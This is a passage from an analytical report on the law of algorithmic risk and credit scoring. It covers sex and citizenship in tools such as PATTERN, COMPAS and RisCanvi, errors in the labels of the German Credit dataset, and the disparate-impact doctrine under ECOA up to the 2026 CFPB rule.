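The men in these figures had longer criminal histories than the women, which would explain part of the gap even on a scale that ignored sex. The PCRA study is better evidence for using sex because it compared men and women with the same score.

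PATTERN affects how soon people leave prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes, or 15 days if they stay at minimum or low risk on both PATTERN scales. Because PATTERN takes sex into account, a prisoner's sex helps determine how quickly they can earn release, even though the federal sentencing guidelines must be neutral as to sex.

### *State v. Loomis*

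The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the leading US decision on risk assessment tools at sentencing. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge received these scores. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to eleven years, six in confinement and the rest under supervision.

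Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, for three reasons. He could not check the score's accuracy because the developer, Northpointe, kept its method secret. The score described groups, although he had a right to an individualized sentence, and it took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. Loomis could not see how COMPAS weighed his answers, but he could check the answers themselves, such as the number of his previous arrests. Group data was acceptable as long as the judge also considered other facts about Loomis.

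Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis believed that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with a "norming" group of their own sex. The court did not settle the question. It reasoned that any tool that did not distinguish between the sexes would "misclassify both genders", so using sex made the scores more accurate, which also benefited defendants.

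That reasoning fits Loomis's account of COMPAS better than the state's. Suppose a raw score of 20 is higher than the scores of 50% of men and 65% of women. If the tool ranks people only against their own sex, a woman with that score gets about 7 out of 10 and a man about 5, even though women may well reoffend less often than men with the same raw score. This norming gives men and women similar score distributions, which is closer to statistical parity than to calibration. The norming would also have helped Loomis if men generally have higher raw scores.

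The court also held that Loomis had not shown by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on his sex. The judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. But if a secret formula includes sex, a defendant has little chance of proving how much sex affected the score, let alone the sentence.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but limited their use. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report that includes a score must state these limits and warn the judge that:

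- Northpointe treats the method as a trade secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Its developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

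None of the warnings mentions sex. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### Group averages and intermediate scrutiny

Loomis did not claim an equal protection violation, so the Wisconsin court did not apply intermediate scrutiny, the usual constitutional test for sex classifications. Under that test, the government must show that treating men and women differently is substantially related to an important objective. Preventing crime is clearly important, so the dispute would be about how closely sex is related to it.

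Loomis did cite the main precedent, *Craig v. Boren* (1976), to support his due-process claim. Oklahoma allowed women to buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. It defended the law with figures showing that police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women. The US Supreme Court struck the law down, holding that "loose-fitting generalities" about groups did not justify it.

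Whether risk assessment tools fare better than Oklahoma's law depends on how a court measures the fit between sex and the predicted conduct. Young men in Oklahoma were about eleven times as likely as young women to be arrested, whereas men in the PCRA's moderate band are only 1.4 times as likely as women in that band to reoffend. But Oklahoma restricted all young men because of the conduct of one in fifty, while about half of the men in the moderate band reoffend. A tool also combines sex with a person's record, which makes the generalisation narrower.

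Critics reply that a prediction based on sex still relies on a group average, even if it is more accurate. Sonja Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, argues that equal protection does not let governments classify people by sex on the basis of statistical generalisations, even well-supported ones. A tool that uses sex will give a man a higher score than a woman whose other recorded details are the same. Predictions from age and past convictions also rely on generalisations, but courts do not require the same justification for using them.

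Supporters of these tools answer that leaving sex out harms women, who then face stricter treatment than their risk warrants. The argument is serious, but under intermediate scrutiny the government would have to support it with evidence about the tool it uses. In *Loomis*, Wisconsin had no validation study of its own, and the court did not know how COMPAS used sex.

*How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that state laws differ on the use of sex as a risk factor. California and Pennsylvania list sex among their risk factors, while the rules in Illinois and Oregon include neither sex nor age. New Jersey requires that recommendations on pretrial release not discriminate based on gender. Nguyen and colleagues read this as a rule against using sex as an input, but a developer could argue that a tool that ignores sex is itself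 discriminatory if it overstates women's risk.

### Insurance premiums in the European Union

European law addressed the same question in insurance, where companies had long used accurate data on sex. A 2004 directive on equal treatment in goods and services required equal premiums for men and women, but let member states exempt insurers with reliable statistics showing that sex was a determining factor in risk. Young women could therefore pay less than young men for car insurance.

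The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged the exemption, and in 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. The court held that an exemption with no time limit contradicted the directive's aim of equal premiums. It did not find that the insurers' statistics were wrong. Insurers could no longer charge new customers different prices because of their sex, but they could still use other facts about a driver. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal took a similar approach to credit when it ruled against a lender that had used sex in its scoring.

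US employment law had already moved in this direction. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court barred an employer from requiring women to pay more than men into a pension plan, even though women live longer on average. It held that Title VII protects individuals, and that no one could know whether a particular woman would live longer than the average man.

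### Blindness or calibration

US lending law prohibits using sex as a model input, even when this makes a model less accurate for women. PATTERN and the CSRA are instead designed to be calibrated by sex, so that a given score means the same risk for a woman as for a man. When men and women with the same recorded facts have different risks, a model that makes full use of those facts generally cannot both ignore sex and be calibrated by sex.

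No general rule requires calibration in criminal justice. Some authorities calibrate for sex, others use sex-blind tools, and the US Supreme Court has not ruled on the issue. Authorities that calibrate for sex do not do the same for race. The National Institute of Justice found that PATTERN's general scales overpredict reoffending among Black, Hispanic and Asian people compared with white people. Separate scales by race might correct this, but they would face strict scrutiny.

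Congress lets lenders use age in credit scoring, but not to the disadvantage of older applicants. It could have made a similar compromise for sex, allowing a model to score women higher because they are safer borrowers but never to count being a woman against an applicant. Men with the same finances would then be more likely to be refused or charged higher rates because of their sex, which ECOA currently forbids.

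## Citizenship, immigration status and foreign origin

A lender's file may mark someone as foreign because of their birthplace, passport, visa or a guess at their ethnicity. Suppose a woman born in Mexico has become a US citizen. Her national origin is Mexican, and official US statistics count her ethnicity as Hispanic. Her brother, a permanent resident, shares her national origin and ethnicity but is legally an alien (a noncitizen). Their cousin, who has a student visa, differs from the brother only in immigration status. ECOA forbids a lender to refuse any of the three because they come from Mexico, but it does not stop the lender from treating the cousin differently because of his visa.

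The Supreme Court distinguished citizenship from national origin in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co.* (1973). Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in San Antonio, applied to be a seamstress at a company that hired only US citizens. More than 96% of the company's workers there were of Mexican ancestry, so it was not rejecting people because of their Mexican origin. The Court ruled against her because Title VII covers national origin but not citizenship. It added that a citizenship rule would be unlawful if it had the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin.

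### Immigration status under ECOA

The official commentary on Regulation B makes a similar distinction for credit. A lender may not refuse people because they come from a particular country, but it may consider their immigration status, since debts may be harder to collect from someone who leaves the United States. In the commentary's example, a lender may treat a long-time permanent resident differently from a student on a temporary visa.

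This is blindness to one attribute but not to another. If x is an applicant's finances, s their immigration status and o their country of origin, the rule requires

d(x, s, o) = d(x, s, o′) for any two countries o and o′.

A lender must make the same decision for an Indian student and a French student who have the same visa and the same finances, but it may treat both less favorably than a permanent resident.

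However, some immigration statuses depend on origin. For example, the government grants Temporary Protected Status almost entirely to citizens of countries it has designated as unsafe to return to. A lender that refused everyone with that status would satisfy the formula while turning away people from a short list of countries.

In October 2023 the CFPB and the Justice Department warned lenders about such problems in a joint statement. One example was a lender that considers how long applicants have had a Social Security number, which could be a proxy for race or national origin. Another was a blanket policy for certain groups of noncitizens that went beyond what the lender needed to judge repayment or meet its legal obligations.

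The agencies withdrew the 2023 statement on 12 January 2026. Their main reason, given in the CFPB's *Withdrawal of Joint Statement on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2026), was that it might have led lenders to think ECOA limits the consideration of immigration status. They added, "No such limitation exists". The withdrawal had limited legal effect. The statement was never binding, the agencies acknowledged that consumers' rights under ECOA were unchanged, and Regulation B still forbids lenders to use any information to discriminate on a prohibited basis. A bank that demanded immigration papers only from applicants with Spanish surnames would still risk a claim.

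Federal regulators have since begun to encourage lenders to consider immigration status. In May 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on credit for people without legal status. According to Quartz (2026), the order does not require banks to collect customers' citizenship data, although earlier reports had suggested it would.

The CFPB followed with a statement on ability to repay, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 8 June. The Truth in Lending Act requires mortgage lenders and credit card issuers to assess whether a borrower can repay. The CFPB says they may consider immigration status in this assessment, and must do so if the application or other records indicate that it will change the borrower's ability to repay. For example, a lender might learn that an applicant has no right to work and could be deported, which would end their US wages. The statement does not have the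 force of law.

The CFPB also suggests that an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number may indicate that someone is in the country unlawfully. The IRS issues these numbers to people who cannot get a Social Security number, including some who are in the country lawfully, such as the spouses of certain visa holders. A model that used the number as a sign of unlawful presence would misclassify those lawfully present.

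In July 2026, the FDIC, NCUA and OCC, which regulate banks and credit unions, issued *Interagency Guidance on Lending to Individuals Not Legally Authorized to Work*. They warned that these borrowers may be riskier because they can lose a job and be unable to find another lawfully, and because lenders may struggle to find them or repossess their cars. These reasons are plausible, but the agencies cited no figures on how often such borrowers default.

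### Section 1981 and noncitizen borrowers

A lender that follows this guidance must also consider section 1981, the 1866 law on discrimination in contracts, including loans. It gives everyone in the United States the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". Congress extended it from citizens to all persons in 1870, partly to protect Chinese immigrants in California. Several federal courts have therefore concluded that it prohibits discrimination based on alienage as well as race.

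Courts have disagreed about whether section 1981 protects noncitizens from discrimination by private companies. In *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled against an Indian citizen who had been refused a credit card by a bank, holding that section 1981 did not bar private discrimination against noncitizens. Congress amended the law in 1991 to state that it applies to private discrimination, without mentioning noncitizens. In 1998, another appeals court held that the amended law does bar private discrimination against them.

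The best-known application to modern lending is *Perez v. Wells Fargo*, in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2017). The six plaintiffs had permission to work under Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a programme that protects some people who came to the country as children from being deported. They alleged that Wells Fargo refused them student loans, credit cards and other credit because of their status. According to the complaint, the bank accepted permanent residents who had a citizen cosigner but would not consider DACA recipients even with one.

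Wells Fargo argued that ECOA, the newer and more specific law, displaced section 1981 and did not protect noncitizens. The court disagreed because a lender can obey both laws by not discriminating on any ground that either one prohibits. It also noted that Regulation B lets lenders "inquire about" and "consider" immigration status but does not expressly permit them to refuse someone solely because of it.

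The court did not question a lender's right to consider anything relevant to creditworthiness, and a section 1981 claim requires proof of intent. The dispute is therefore about whether immigration status itself bears on creditworthiness or is a substitute for finding out the facts that do. Wells Fargo's alleged rule looks more like a substitute, since the bank could have pursued a citizen cosigner just as easily for a DACA recipient's debt as for a permanent resident's.

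The same court followed *Perez* in *Camacho v. Alliant Credit Union*. Yuliana Camacho applied for a $43,443 car loan with her husband, a US citizen, as cosigner. Alliant approved it provisionally, then told her it did not lend "on DACA status". In its *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2023), the court ruled that lending to other noncitizens was not a defence, since a lender can discriminate against some noncitizens without refusing them all. In both cases the court had to assume that the borrowers' allegations were true, so it decided only that the claims could proceed.

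Few cases get further. In 2025 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a DACA recipient's suit against a credit union. The president of the civil rights group MALDEF told CU Times (2025) that the outcome depended on the borrower having applied through a third party, not on whether alienage discrimination is lawful.

*Perez Fernandez v. Municipal Credit Union* could have tested a milder policy than refusal. A DACA recipient in New York alleged that the credit union had approved him for a five-year car loan and then offered only a two-year one because of his status (Beaudoin, 2026). DACA work permits last two years, so the lender could have argued that it was matching the loan to the period in which he was sure to be allowed to work. He could have answered that most recipients renew their permits. The parties settled, and the case ended in July 2026 without a ruling.

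*CFPB's Immigration Status Guidance Creates a Compliance Catch-22 for Creditors* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) describes the resulting dilemma of how lenders can take immigration status into account without violating bans on national-origin discrimination. Section 1981 adds to the difficulty, because the CFPB has taken no position on its scope and federal guidance cannot repeal a statute. A lender probably has a better defence if it assesses how long each applicant's income is likely to last, and treats a citizen on a one-year contract like a noncitizen with a one-year permit. A rule that automatically rejects applicants with certain immigration statuses is riskier. Massachusetts accused the student lender Earnest of using such a rule before their 2025 settlement.

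### Nationality in European credit law

In EU law, "nationality" usually means citizenship. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers race and ethnic origin, and it applies to goods and services as well as employment (Regoli, Castelnovo et al., 2023, *Fair Enough?*). But Article 3(2) excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. A bank that turned away Turkish citizens could say that it was applying a nationality rule, and an applicant relying on the directive would have to show discrimination by ethnic origin.

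The EU's Court of Justice has read "ethnic origin" narrowly. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a car buyer for extra identification because his driving licence showed that he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. He was a Danish citizen, so the request was not based on his nationality. The Court held that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin, and it found no discrimination under the Race Equality Directive.

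Article 18 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids discrimination based on nationality within the scope of the EU treaties, as the European Commission's *Answer for question E-000321/25* (2025) confirms. The Court of Justice has applied it to EU citizens in other member states, such as an Italian living in Spain, but not to citizens of non-EU countries.

The European Union's Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 6* (2023), requires member states to ensure that the conditions for getting credit do not discriminate against consumers "legally resident in the Union" because of their nationality or place of residence. It therefore protects a Moroccan citizen living legally in Spain, but not someone without legal residence. It also covers every ground in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including sex, race, ethnic origin and language.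 The directive applies to most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not to mortgages.

Article 6 still allows lenders to offer different conditions "duly justified by objective criteria". A lender might argue that a residence permit expiring next year is such a criterion for a five-year loan. This argument is harder to make for a permanent resident, who is no more likely to have to leave than many citizens are to move abroad. Article 6 does not specify how much evidence a lender needs.

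Member states had to apply the new rules from 20 November 2026, and many were late in writing them into national law. In January the European Commission gave more than 20 countries two months to notify it of their measures on consumer finance, including credit, according to MLex's *EU tells more than 20 countries to apply consumer finance laws* (2026). Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reported that Spain had still not passed its reform when the rules were due to apply. A directive binds governments, and a borrower generally cannot enforce one directly against a private bank, so the Moroccan borrower must rely mainly on existing Spanish rules until Spain passes its law.

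### Noncitizens in criminal courts

US sentencing law also distinguishes foreign origin from citizenship. Congress required the federal guidelines to be neutral about national origin, but did not mention citizenship. Under the Constitution, courts generally apply strict scrutiny when a state classifies people by alienage, as the Supreme Court did for welfare benefits in *Graham v. Richardson* (1971). They are far more lenient when Congress does the same, because it controls immigration.

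That leniency does not allow a judge to punish someone more harshly for being foreign. In *United States v. Onwuemene* (1991), a judge gave a Nigerian man a sentence at the top of the guideline range, partly because he had repaid the country's hospitality by committing a crime. The appeals court held that the judge had violated the man's constitutional rights and ordered a new sentence.

Because few judges explain themselves this openly, researchers look for patterns across many cases. *Citizenship and Punishment* (Light, Massoglia and King, 2014) analysed several years of sentences in US federal courts and found that noncitizens received harsher sentences than comparable citizens. Citizenship predicted sentences more strongly than race or ethnicity did, and accounting for it substantially reduced the gap between Hispanic and white defendants.

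When data omit citizenship, a disparity between citizens and noncitizens can look like one based on ethnicity. Suppose judges imprison 60% of citizens and 90% of noncitizens, whatever their ethnicity. If 40% of Hispanic defendants and 5% of white defendants are noncitizens, judges will imprison 72% of Hispanic defendants and 61.5% of white defendants. An analyst who has data on ethnicity but not citizenship would find a gap of 10.5 percentage points and might wrongly conclude that judges were responding to ethnicity. Hispanic defendants as a group would still be imprisoned more often, but a remedy aimed at judges' views of ethnicity would not remove the gap.

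Sentencing data can't fully show why noncitizens fare worse. Judges may doubt that someone facing deportation will complete probation, or they may be hostile to foreigners, and court records rarely show which. Immigration law also affects prisoners after sentencing. Under the First Step Act, those with a final deportation order cannot use the time credits that PATTERN helps determine, even if their risk score is low.

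### RisCanvi and young offenders in Catalonia

Catalonia, a region of Spain, has used a risk assessment tool called RisCanvi in its prisons since 2009. Prison staff consider its results when they assess prisoners for parole, decide how restrictive a prisoner's conditions should be and plan rehabilitation. Their assessments inform judges' decisions on parole.

Singh and Castillo (2026), who also looked for fairer models of similar accuracy, describe RisCanvi in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. RisCanvi applies logistic regression to 43 facts about a prisoner to predict whether they will return to prison under a new sentence within five years of release. Twenty of these facts are fixed, such as age at first offence, and 23 can change, such as level of education. Two thresholds divide the scores into low, medium and high risk.

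Singh and Castillo assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. The reoffending rate was 37% for the 11,785 releases of Spanish nationals and 42% for the 5,757 releases of foreigners. They also tested RisCanvi on 1,881 releases from 2019, a group in which 29% reoffended. Its false positive rate was 5.2% and its false negative rate was 84.3%, so it wrongly flagged about 70 of the roughly 1,340 people who did not return to prison and missed about 460 of the 545 who did.

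Singh and Castillo report that a 2024 external audit by the firm Dribia had already found a high false negative rate and significant differences in false positive rates between nationals and foreigners. In their own 2019 data, the largest gap in false positive rates between any two of the groups they compared by age, sex and nationality was 7.5 percentage points, so the gap between nationals and foreigners as a whole cannot have been larger. Even a gap of a few points would matter, because only about one in twenty people who stay out of prison is wrongly flagged, and one group could be wrongly flagged at twice the rate of another.

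Return to prison may also measure reoffending differently for foreigners and nationals. Someone whom Spain deports after release cannot easily return to a Catalan prison. If RisCanvi rated that person high risk and they reoffended in another country, the records would show a false positive. Deportations could therefore raise the measured false positive rate for foreigners and lower their measured base rate. To correct for this, an auditor would need to know who had left the country.

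*Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (Tolan, Miron and colleagues, 2019) used data on young offenders in Catalonia to compare machine-learning models with SAVRY, a checklist that professionals use to judge the risk of violence by young people. The models predicted reoffending somewhat better. But among young people who did not reoffend, the models were considerably more likely to label foreigners high risk than Spanish nationals, whereas SAVRY's rates were broadly similar for the two groups. Proxies for nationality could produce such a gap even in a model without nationality as an input.

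### The "foreign worker" column in German Credit

Much of the research on fair lending models uses German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the three most popular datasets in fairness research. The dataset records whether each borrower repaid, along with 20 facts about the loan and borrower, including whether the borrower was a "foreign worker".

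Only 37 of the 1,000 borrowers in the German Credit dataset were foreign workers. The documentation that most researchers have used reverses the labels and gives the number as 963, which would be extraordinary for a regional German bank. The statistician Ulrike Grömping found the error by tracing the data back to older German sources, and reported it in *South German Credit Data* (2019).

Of the 963 loans, 296 (31%) went bad, compared with 4 of the 37 (11%). The old labels therefore make foreign workers appear nearly three times as likely to default as other borrowers, when in this sample they defaulted much less often. Four defaults are also too few for a reliable estimate, since one more would raise the rate by almost three percentage points. The dataset deliberately includes a far higher share of bad loans than the bank normally had. It contains no refused applicants, so it can't show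 whether the bank turned foreign workers away.

The dataset has no separate column for sex. Researchers usually infer it from a column that combines sex with marital status, and Grömping found further errors in that column.

| Code | Usual label | Grömping's correction | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A91 | Divorced or separated man | Divorced or separated man | 50 |
| A92 | Divorced, separated or married woman | Single man, or woman who is not single | 310 |
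| A93 | Single man | Married or widowed man | 548 |
| A94 | Married or widowed man | Single woman | 92 |

Of the 690 people usually labelled as men, 92 were single women, and the 310 usually labelled as women include an unknown number of single men. The true number of women could be anywhere from 92 to 402, and no recoding of this column can recover it. AI Fairness 360, a widely used software toolkit built at IBM, uses the usual labels, so a user who compares "men" and "women" in it is partly comparing people by marital status, a separate protected attribute under ECOA.

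Mathematicians can still use these columns to check whether an algorithm equalises approval rates between two groups of records, but not to show that it reduces sex discrimination or protects immigrants. Even with its labels corrected, the "foreign worker" column does not give a borrower's nationality, ethnicity or residence status. An Italian and a Turk working in Munich in 1974 would have the same entry, although Article 18 would protect only the Italian today. A US researcher could not treat the column as national origin either, because a German citizen born in Turkey might well be recorded as a local.

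## How a disparate-impact claim works in lending

Suppose a bank refuses to make home loans of less than $60,000. The rule does not mention race, but it excludes people who can afford only cheaper houses, and in many cities a disproportionate number of them belong to minority groups. Federal regulators used a similar minimum to illustrate disparate impact in their 1994 policy statement on lending. An applicant who challenges the rule does not have to show that the bank wanted to exclude anyone. The dispute is over whom the minimum excludes, why the bank has it, and whether the bank could do without it.

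### Who has to prove what

The applicant must first identify a practice, here the $60,000 minimum, and prove that it causes a disparity. A gap in the bank's overall lending would not be enough, because it might come from where the bank advertises or who applies. The bank must then justify the minimum, for instance by showing that every loan costs about the same to process, so small loans lose money. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists, such as a lower minimum with a fee that covers the cost.

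The wording of these steps varies. The table compares employment law, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) housing regulation, which covers mortgages, and Regulation B as it stood until July 2026.

| Step | Title VII | HUD's regulation | Regulation B before July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity | Worker proves that a particular practice causes it | Claimant proves that a practice causes it or predictably will | The practice has a disproportionately negative effect |
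| Justification | Employer proves that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | Lender proves that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest | The practice meets a legitimate business need |
| Alternative | Worker proves that one exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it | Claimant proves that a less discriminatory practice could serve the same interest | Less disparate means could not reasonably meet the need as well |

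Regulation B's commentary referred lenders to employment law for the burdens of proof, which the regulation itself did not assign. Small differences in wording can decide a case. Under Regulation B, a less discriminatory alternative had to meet the lender's need "as well" as the existing practice. HUD's regulation has no such phrase, so a plaintiff who proposes a model that is slightly less accurate but much less unequal has a better chance under HUD's test. The federal law on age discrimination in employment favors defendants more than either regulation. An employer wins if its practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a less discriminatory alternative exists.

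### *Inclusive Communities* and robust causality

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the leading case on housing, the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The Inclusive Communities Project, a Dallas nonprofit, helped mainly Black families with housing vouchers find homes in white suburbs. It objected to how a Texas agency gave tax credits to developers of low-income housing. The agency had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed units in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, but for only 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were.

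Justice Kennedy's majority opinion allowed such claims but limited them. A claimant who relies on statistics must identify a policy that causes the disparity, and courts should check this early so that weak cases end quickly. Kennedy wrote that this "robust causality requirement" protects defendants "from being held liable for racial disparities they did not create". When the case returned to the trial court, the judge ruled against the Inclusive Communities Project in 2016 because the nonprofit had not met this requirement. It had objected to the agency's discretion in general without identifying a specific policy that had produced the pattern.

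Kennedy's phrase about disparities that defendants "did not create" could refer to disparities in refusals or to the existing differences that lead to them. The first reading makes more sense, because Duke Power had not created North Carolina's segregated schools but still lost *Griggs*, which Kennedy cited with approval. On this reading, a lender that did not create the differences in income or wealth that its rule picks up may still have caused a disparity if the rule led it to refuse applicants because of those differences.

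Appeals courts disagree about what a plaintiff must show to connect a policy with a disparity. In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), a Virginia landlord required every adult tenant to prove they were in the country lawfully. About 36% of the state's Latino residents were undocumented, compared with about 4% of other residents. The trial judge thought the landlord had not caused this difference, but the appeals court held that the figures were enough to connect the policy with a disparity. In 2019, another appeals court was stricter and upheld the dismissal of a suit against Dallas-area landlords who refused housing vouchers. It found that the complaint had not shown that the refusals, rather than existing housing patterns, had caused the racial disparity.

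### Causation in a model with hundreds of inputs

A minimum loan amount is a single, readable rule, but in a credit model the "practice" could be one input, the threshold or the whole model. Title VII lets a worker challenge an entire decision process if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. The Fair Housing Act and ECOA have no equivalent provision, though a court could adopt the same approach.

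Suppose the lender from the earlier example, which approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B, now uses a model with 300 inputs, including the applicant's district and school. An expert removes the district and retrains the model. Group B's approval rate stays at 50%, because the school carries much the same information. The expert restores the district and removes the school, and again nothing changes. When she removes both, group B's rate rises to 60% while group A's stays at 80%.

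If the court considers one input at a time, neither the district nor the school appears to cause any of the disparity, but together they account for 10 of the 30 percentage points. A claimant should therefore be able to challenge related inputs as a group. Otherwise, a lender could avoid liability by recording the same fact twice. The other 20 points may come from income, debts and hundreds of weaker signals that no expert can separate neatly.

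A claimant could instead challenge the whole model. That makes causation easier to prove, since the model produced all of the refusals. But it also helps the lender at the next step, because most lenders can show that their model as a whole predicts default, while few could justify every input as well. A claimant who can isolate one doubtful input or a small group of them usually has a stronger case.

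Borrowers rarely have the information to do this. A lender must give the main reasons for refusing someone, and NCLC notes that the 2026 rule left this duty in place. But those reasons do not show how a model treats other applicants. If a court demands proof of causation before it lets the borrower see the lender's data, she may lose a good case. State attorneys general and regulators can demand the data during an investigation.

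HUD's 2020 rule would have given lenders a defence for their predictive models. A lender could have shown that the borrowers it approved from the protected group defaulted at least as often as similar approved borrowers outside it. HUD reasoned that the model had then not been too strict with the group. This defence would have brought a form of sufficiency into the law, since it compares outcomes for people who received the same decision. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the rule before it took effect, and HUD reinstated its 2013 version in 2023 (HUD, 2026).

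### From the effects test to the 2026 rule

The Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the regulations under ECOA, added disparate impact to Regulation B in 1977 under the name "effects test". The footnote that added it relied on the Act's legislative history, mainly a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices and should use *Griggs* as a guide. The commentary later gave the example of a minimum income requirement for an overdraft. Such a rule might exclude more women and minority applicants, but it would probably be lawful if income were demonstrably related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

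Federal agencies accepted this reading for decades. Then, on 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He told agencies to give such cases low priority and to review their regulations. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and this one does not stop borrowers or states from suing.

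According to the order, disparate impact creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination whenever groups have different outcomes. That is hard to reconcile with the burdens set out above or with the results of cases. Stacy Seicshnaydre (2013), in *Is Disparate Impact Having Any Impact?*, found that claimants won only about one in five of the Fair Housing Act disparate-impact claims that reached appeals courts over four decades. Compliance still costs lenders money, though, and fear of a lawsuit can affect even those who would win one.

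The CFPB proposed to remove the effects test in November 2025. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and published the final rule on 22 April 2026 without substantive changes. Since 21 July, Regulation B has stated that the Act does not provide for the effects test. The same rule sharply restricted special purpose credit programmes, which serve groups that have trouble getting credit.

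The CFPB argued on policy grounds that lenders who fear disparate-impact claims may consider protected attributes when designing policies, or drop a policy that would have expanded credit. Opponents replied that the proposal gave no examples of this. The concern is plausible because a lender cannot deliberately reduce a racial gap without looking at race at some point. However, looking at results by race is different from deciding an application by race.

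Other agencies have also retreated from disparate impact. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed it from its guidance, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against car dealers and other businesses outside banking, announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims under any law. The FTC said in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* that it would keep pursuing intentional discrimination in lending.

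The FTC had already followed this policy in 2025, when it dropped its ECOA discrimination claim against Asbury, a group of car dealers. It did so because it had no evidence of disparate treatment and could have continued only with a disparate-impact theory.

The policy statement also abandons the FTC's theory that discrimination is an "unfair" practice under general consumer-protection law. The FTC had used that theory in settlements with the dealers Passport Automotive in 2022 and Coulter in 2024. According to the statement, the earlier commissioners had treated the unequal prices themselves as the unlawful practice, without identifying a policy that caused them. Even supporters of disparate-impact liability have reason to take this criticism seriously, because *Inclusive Communities* first requires identifying a policy.

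### The argument over "on the basis of"

ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex or another protected attribute. Whether those words cover unintended effects depends largely on how one reads *Inclusive Communities*. The Court held that a discrimination law allows disparate-impact claims when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as motives, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. It found a reference to consequences in the Fair Housing Act's ban on acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. Title VII has a similar phrase, "otherwise adversely affect".

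ECOA has no such phrase. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, made this omission central to its argument in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (June 2026). It also argued that discriminating against someone ordinarily means noticing a difference and treating them worse for it. On this view, a lender cannot discriminate "on the basis of" a characteristic that played no part in its decision.

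Consumer groups answer that *Griggs* used "on the basis of" when it described disparate impact, three years before Congress put the phrase in ECOA. This gives their reading some support, but the phrase can also describe intentional discrimination. Section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgage lending, gives them a better argument. It forbids lenders to "discriminate against any person" because of race and, like ECOA, does not mention effects. *Inclusive Communities* nevertheless held that it allows disparate-impact claims.

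The CFPB replies that nearby provisions support reading section 805 to cover discriminatory effects. The preceding section contains the phrase "otherwise make unavailable", and an exemption allows property appraisers to consider factors other than race and the other protected attributes. That exemption would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were unlawful, because someone who considers only other factors is not discriminating intentionally. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, allow lenders to do things that might otherwise be disparate treatment, such as using age in a sound scoring system.

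Consumer groups also cite ECOA's rule on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. They argue that a lender must therefore be able to violate the Act unintentionally. The CFPB says the rule may refer to degrees of intent. A simpler answer is that ECOA also requires lenders to send notices, and a lender can fail to send one by accident.

The two sides also disagree about the 1976 Senate report. The CFPB gives it little weight because the text of ECOA does not mention effects. The FTC adds that Congress had chosen the word "discriminate" two years earlier. But by the CFPB's own account, Congress re-enacted all of ECOA in 1976 and added race to it in the same law. The report is therefore evidence of how the Congress that banned racial discrimination in credit understood the law. Still, a committee report is not a statute, and the current Supreme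 Court gives such reports little weight.

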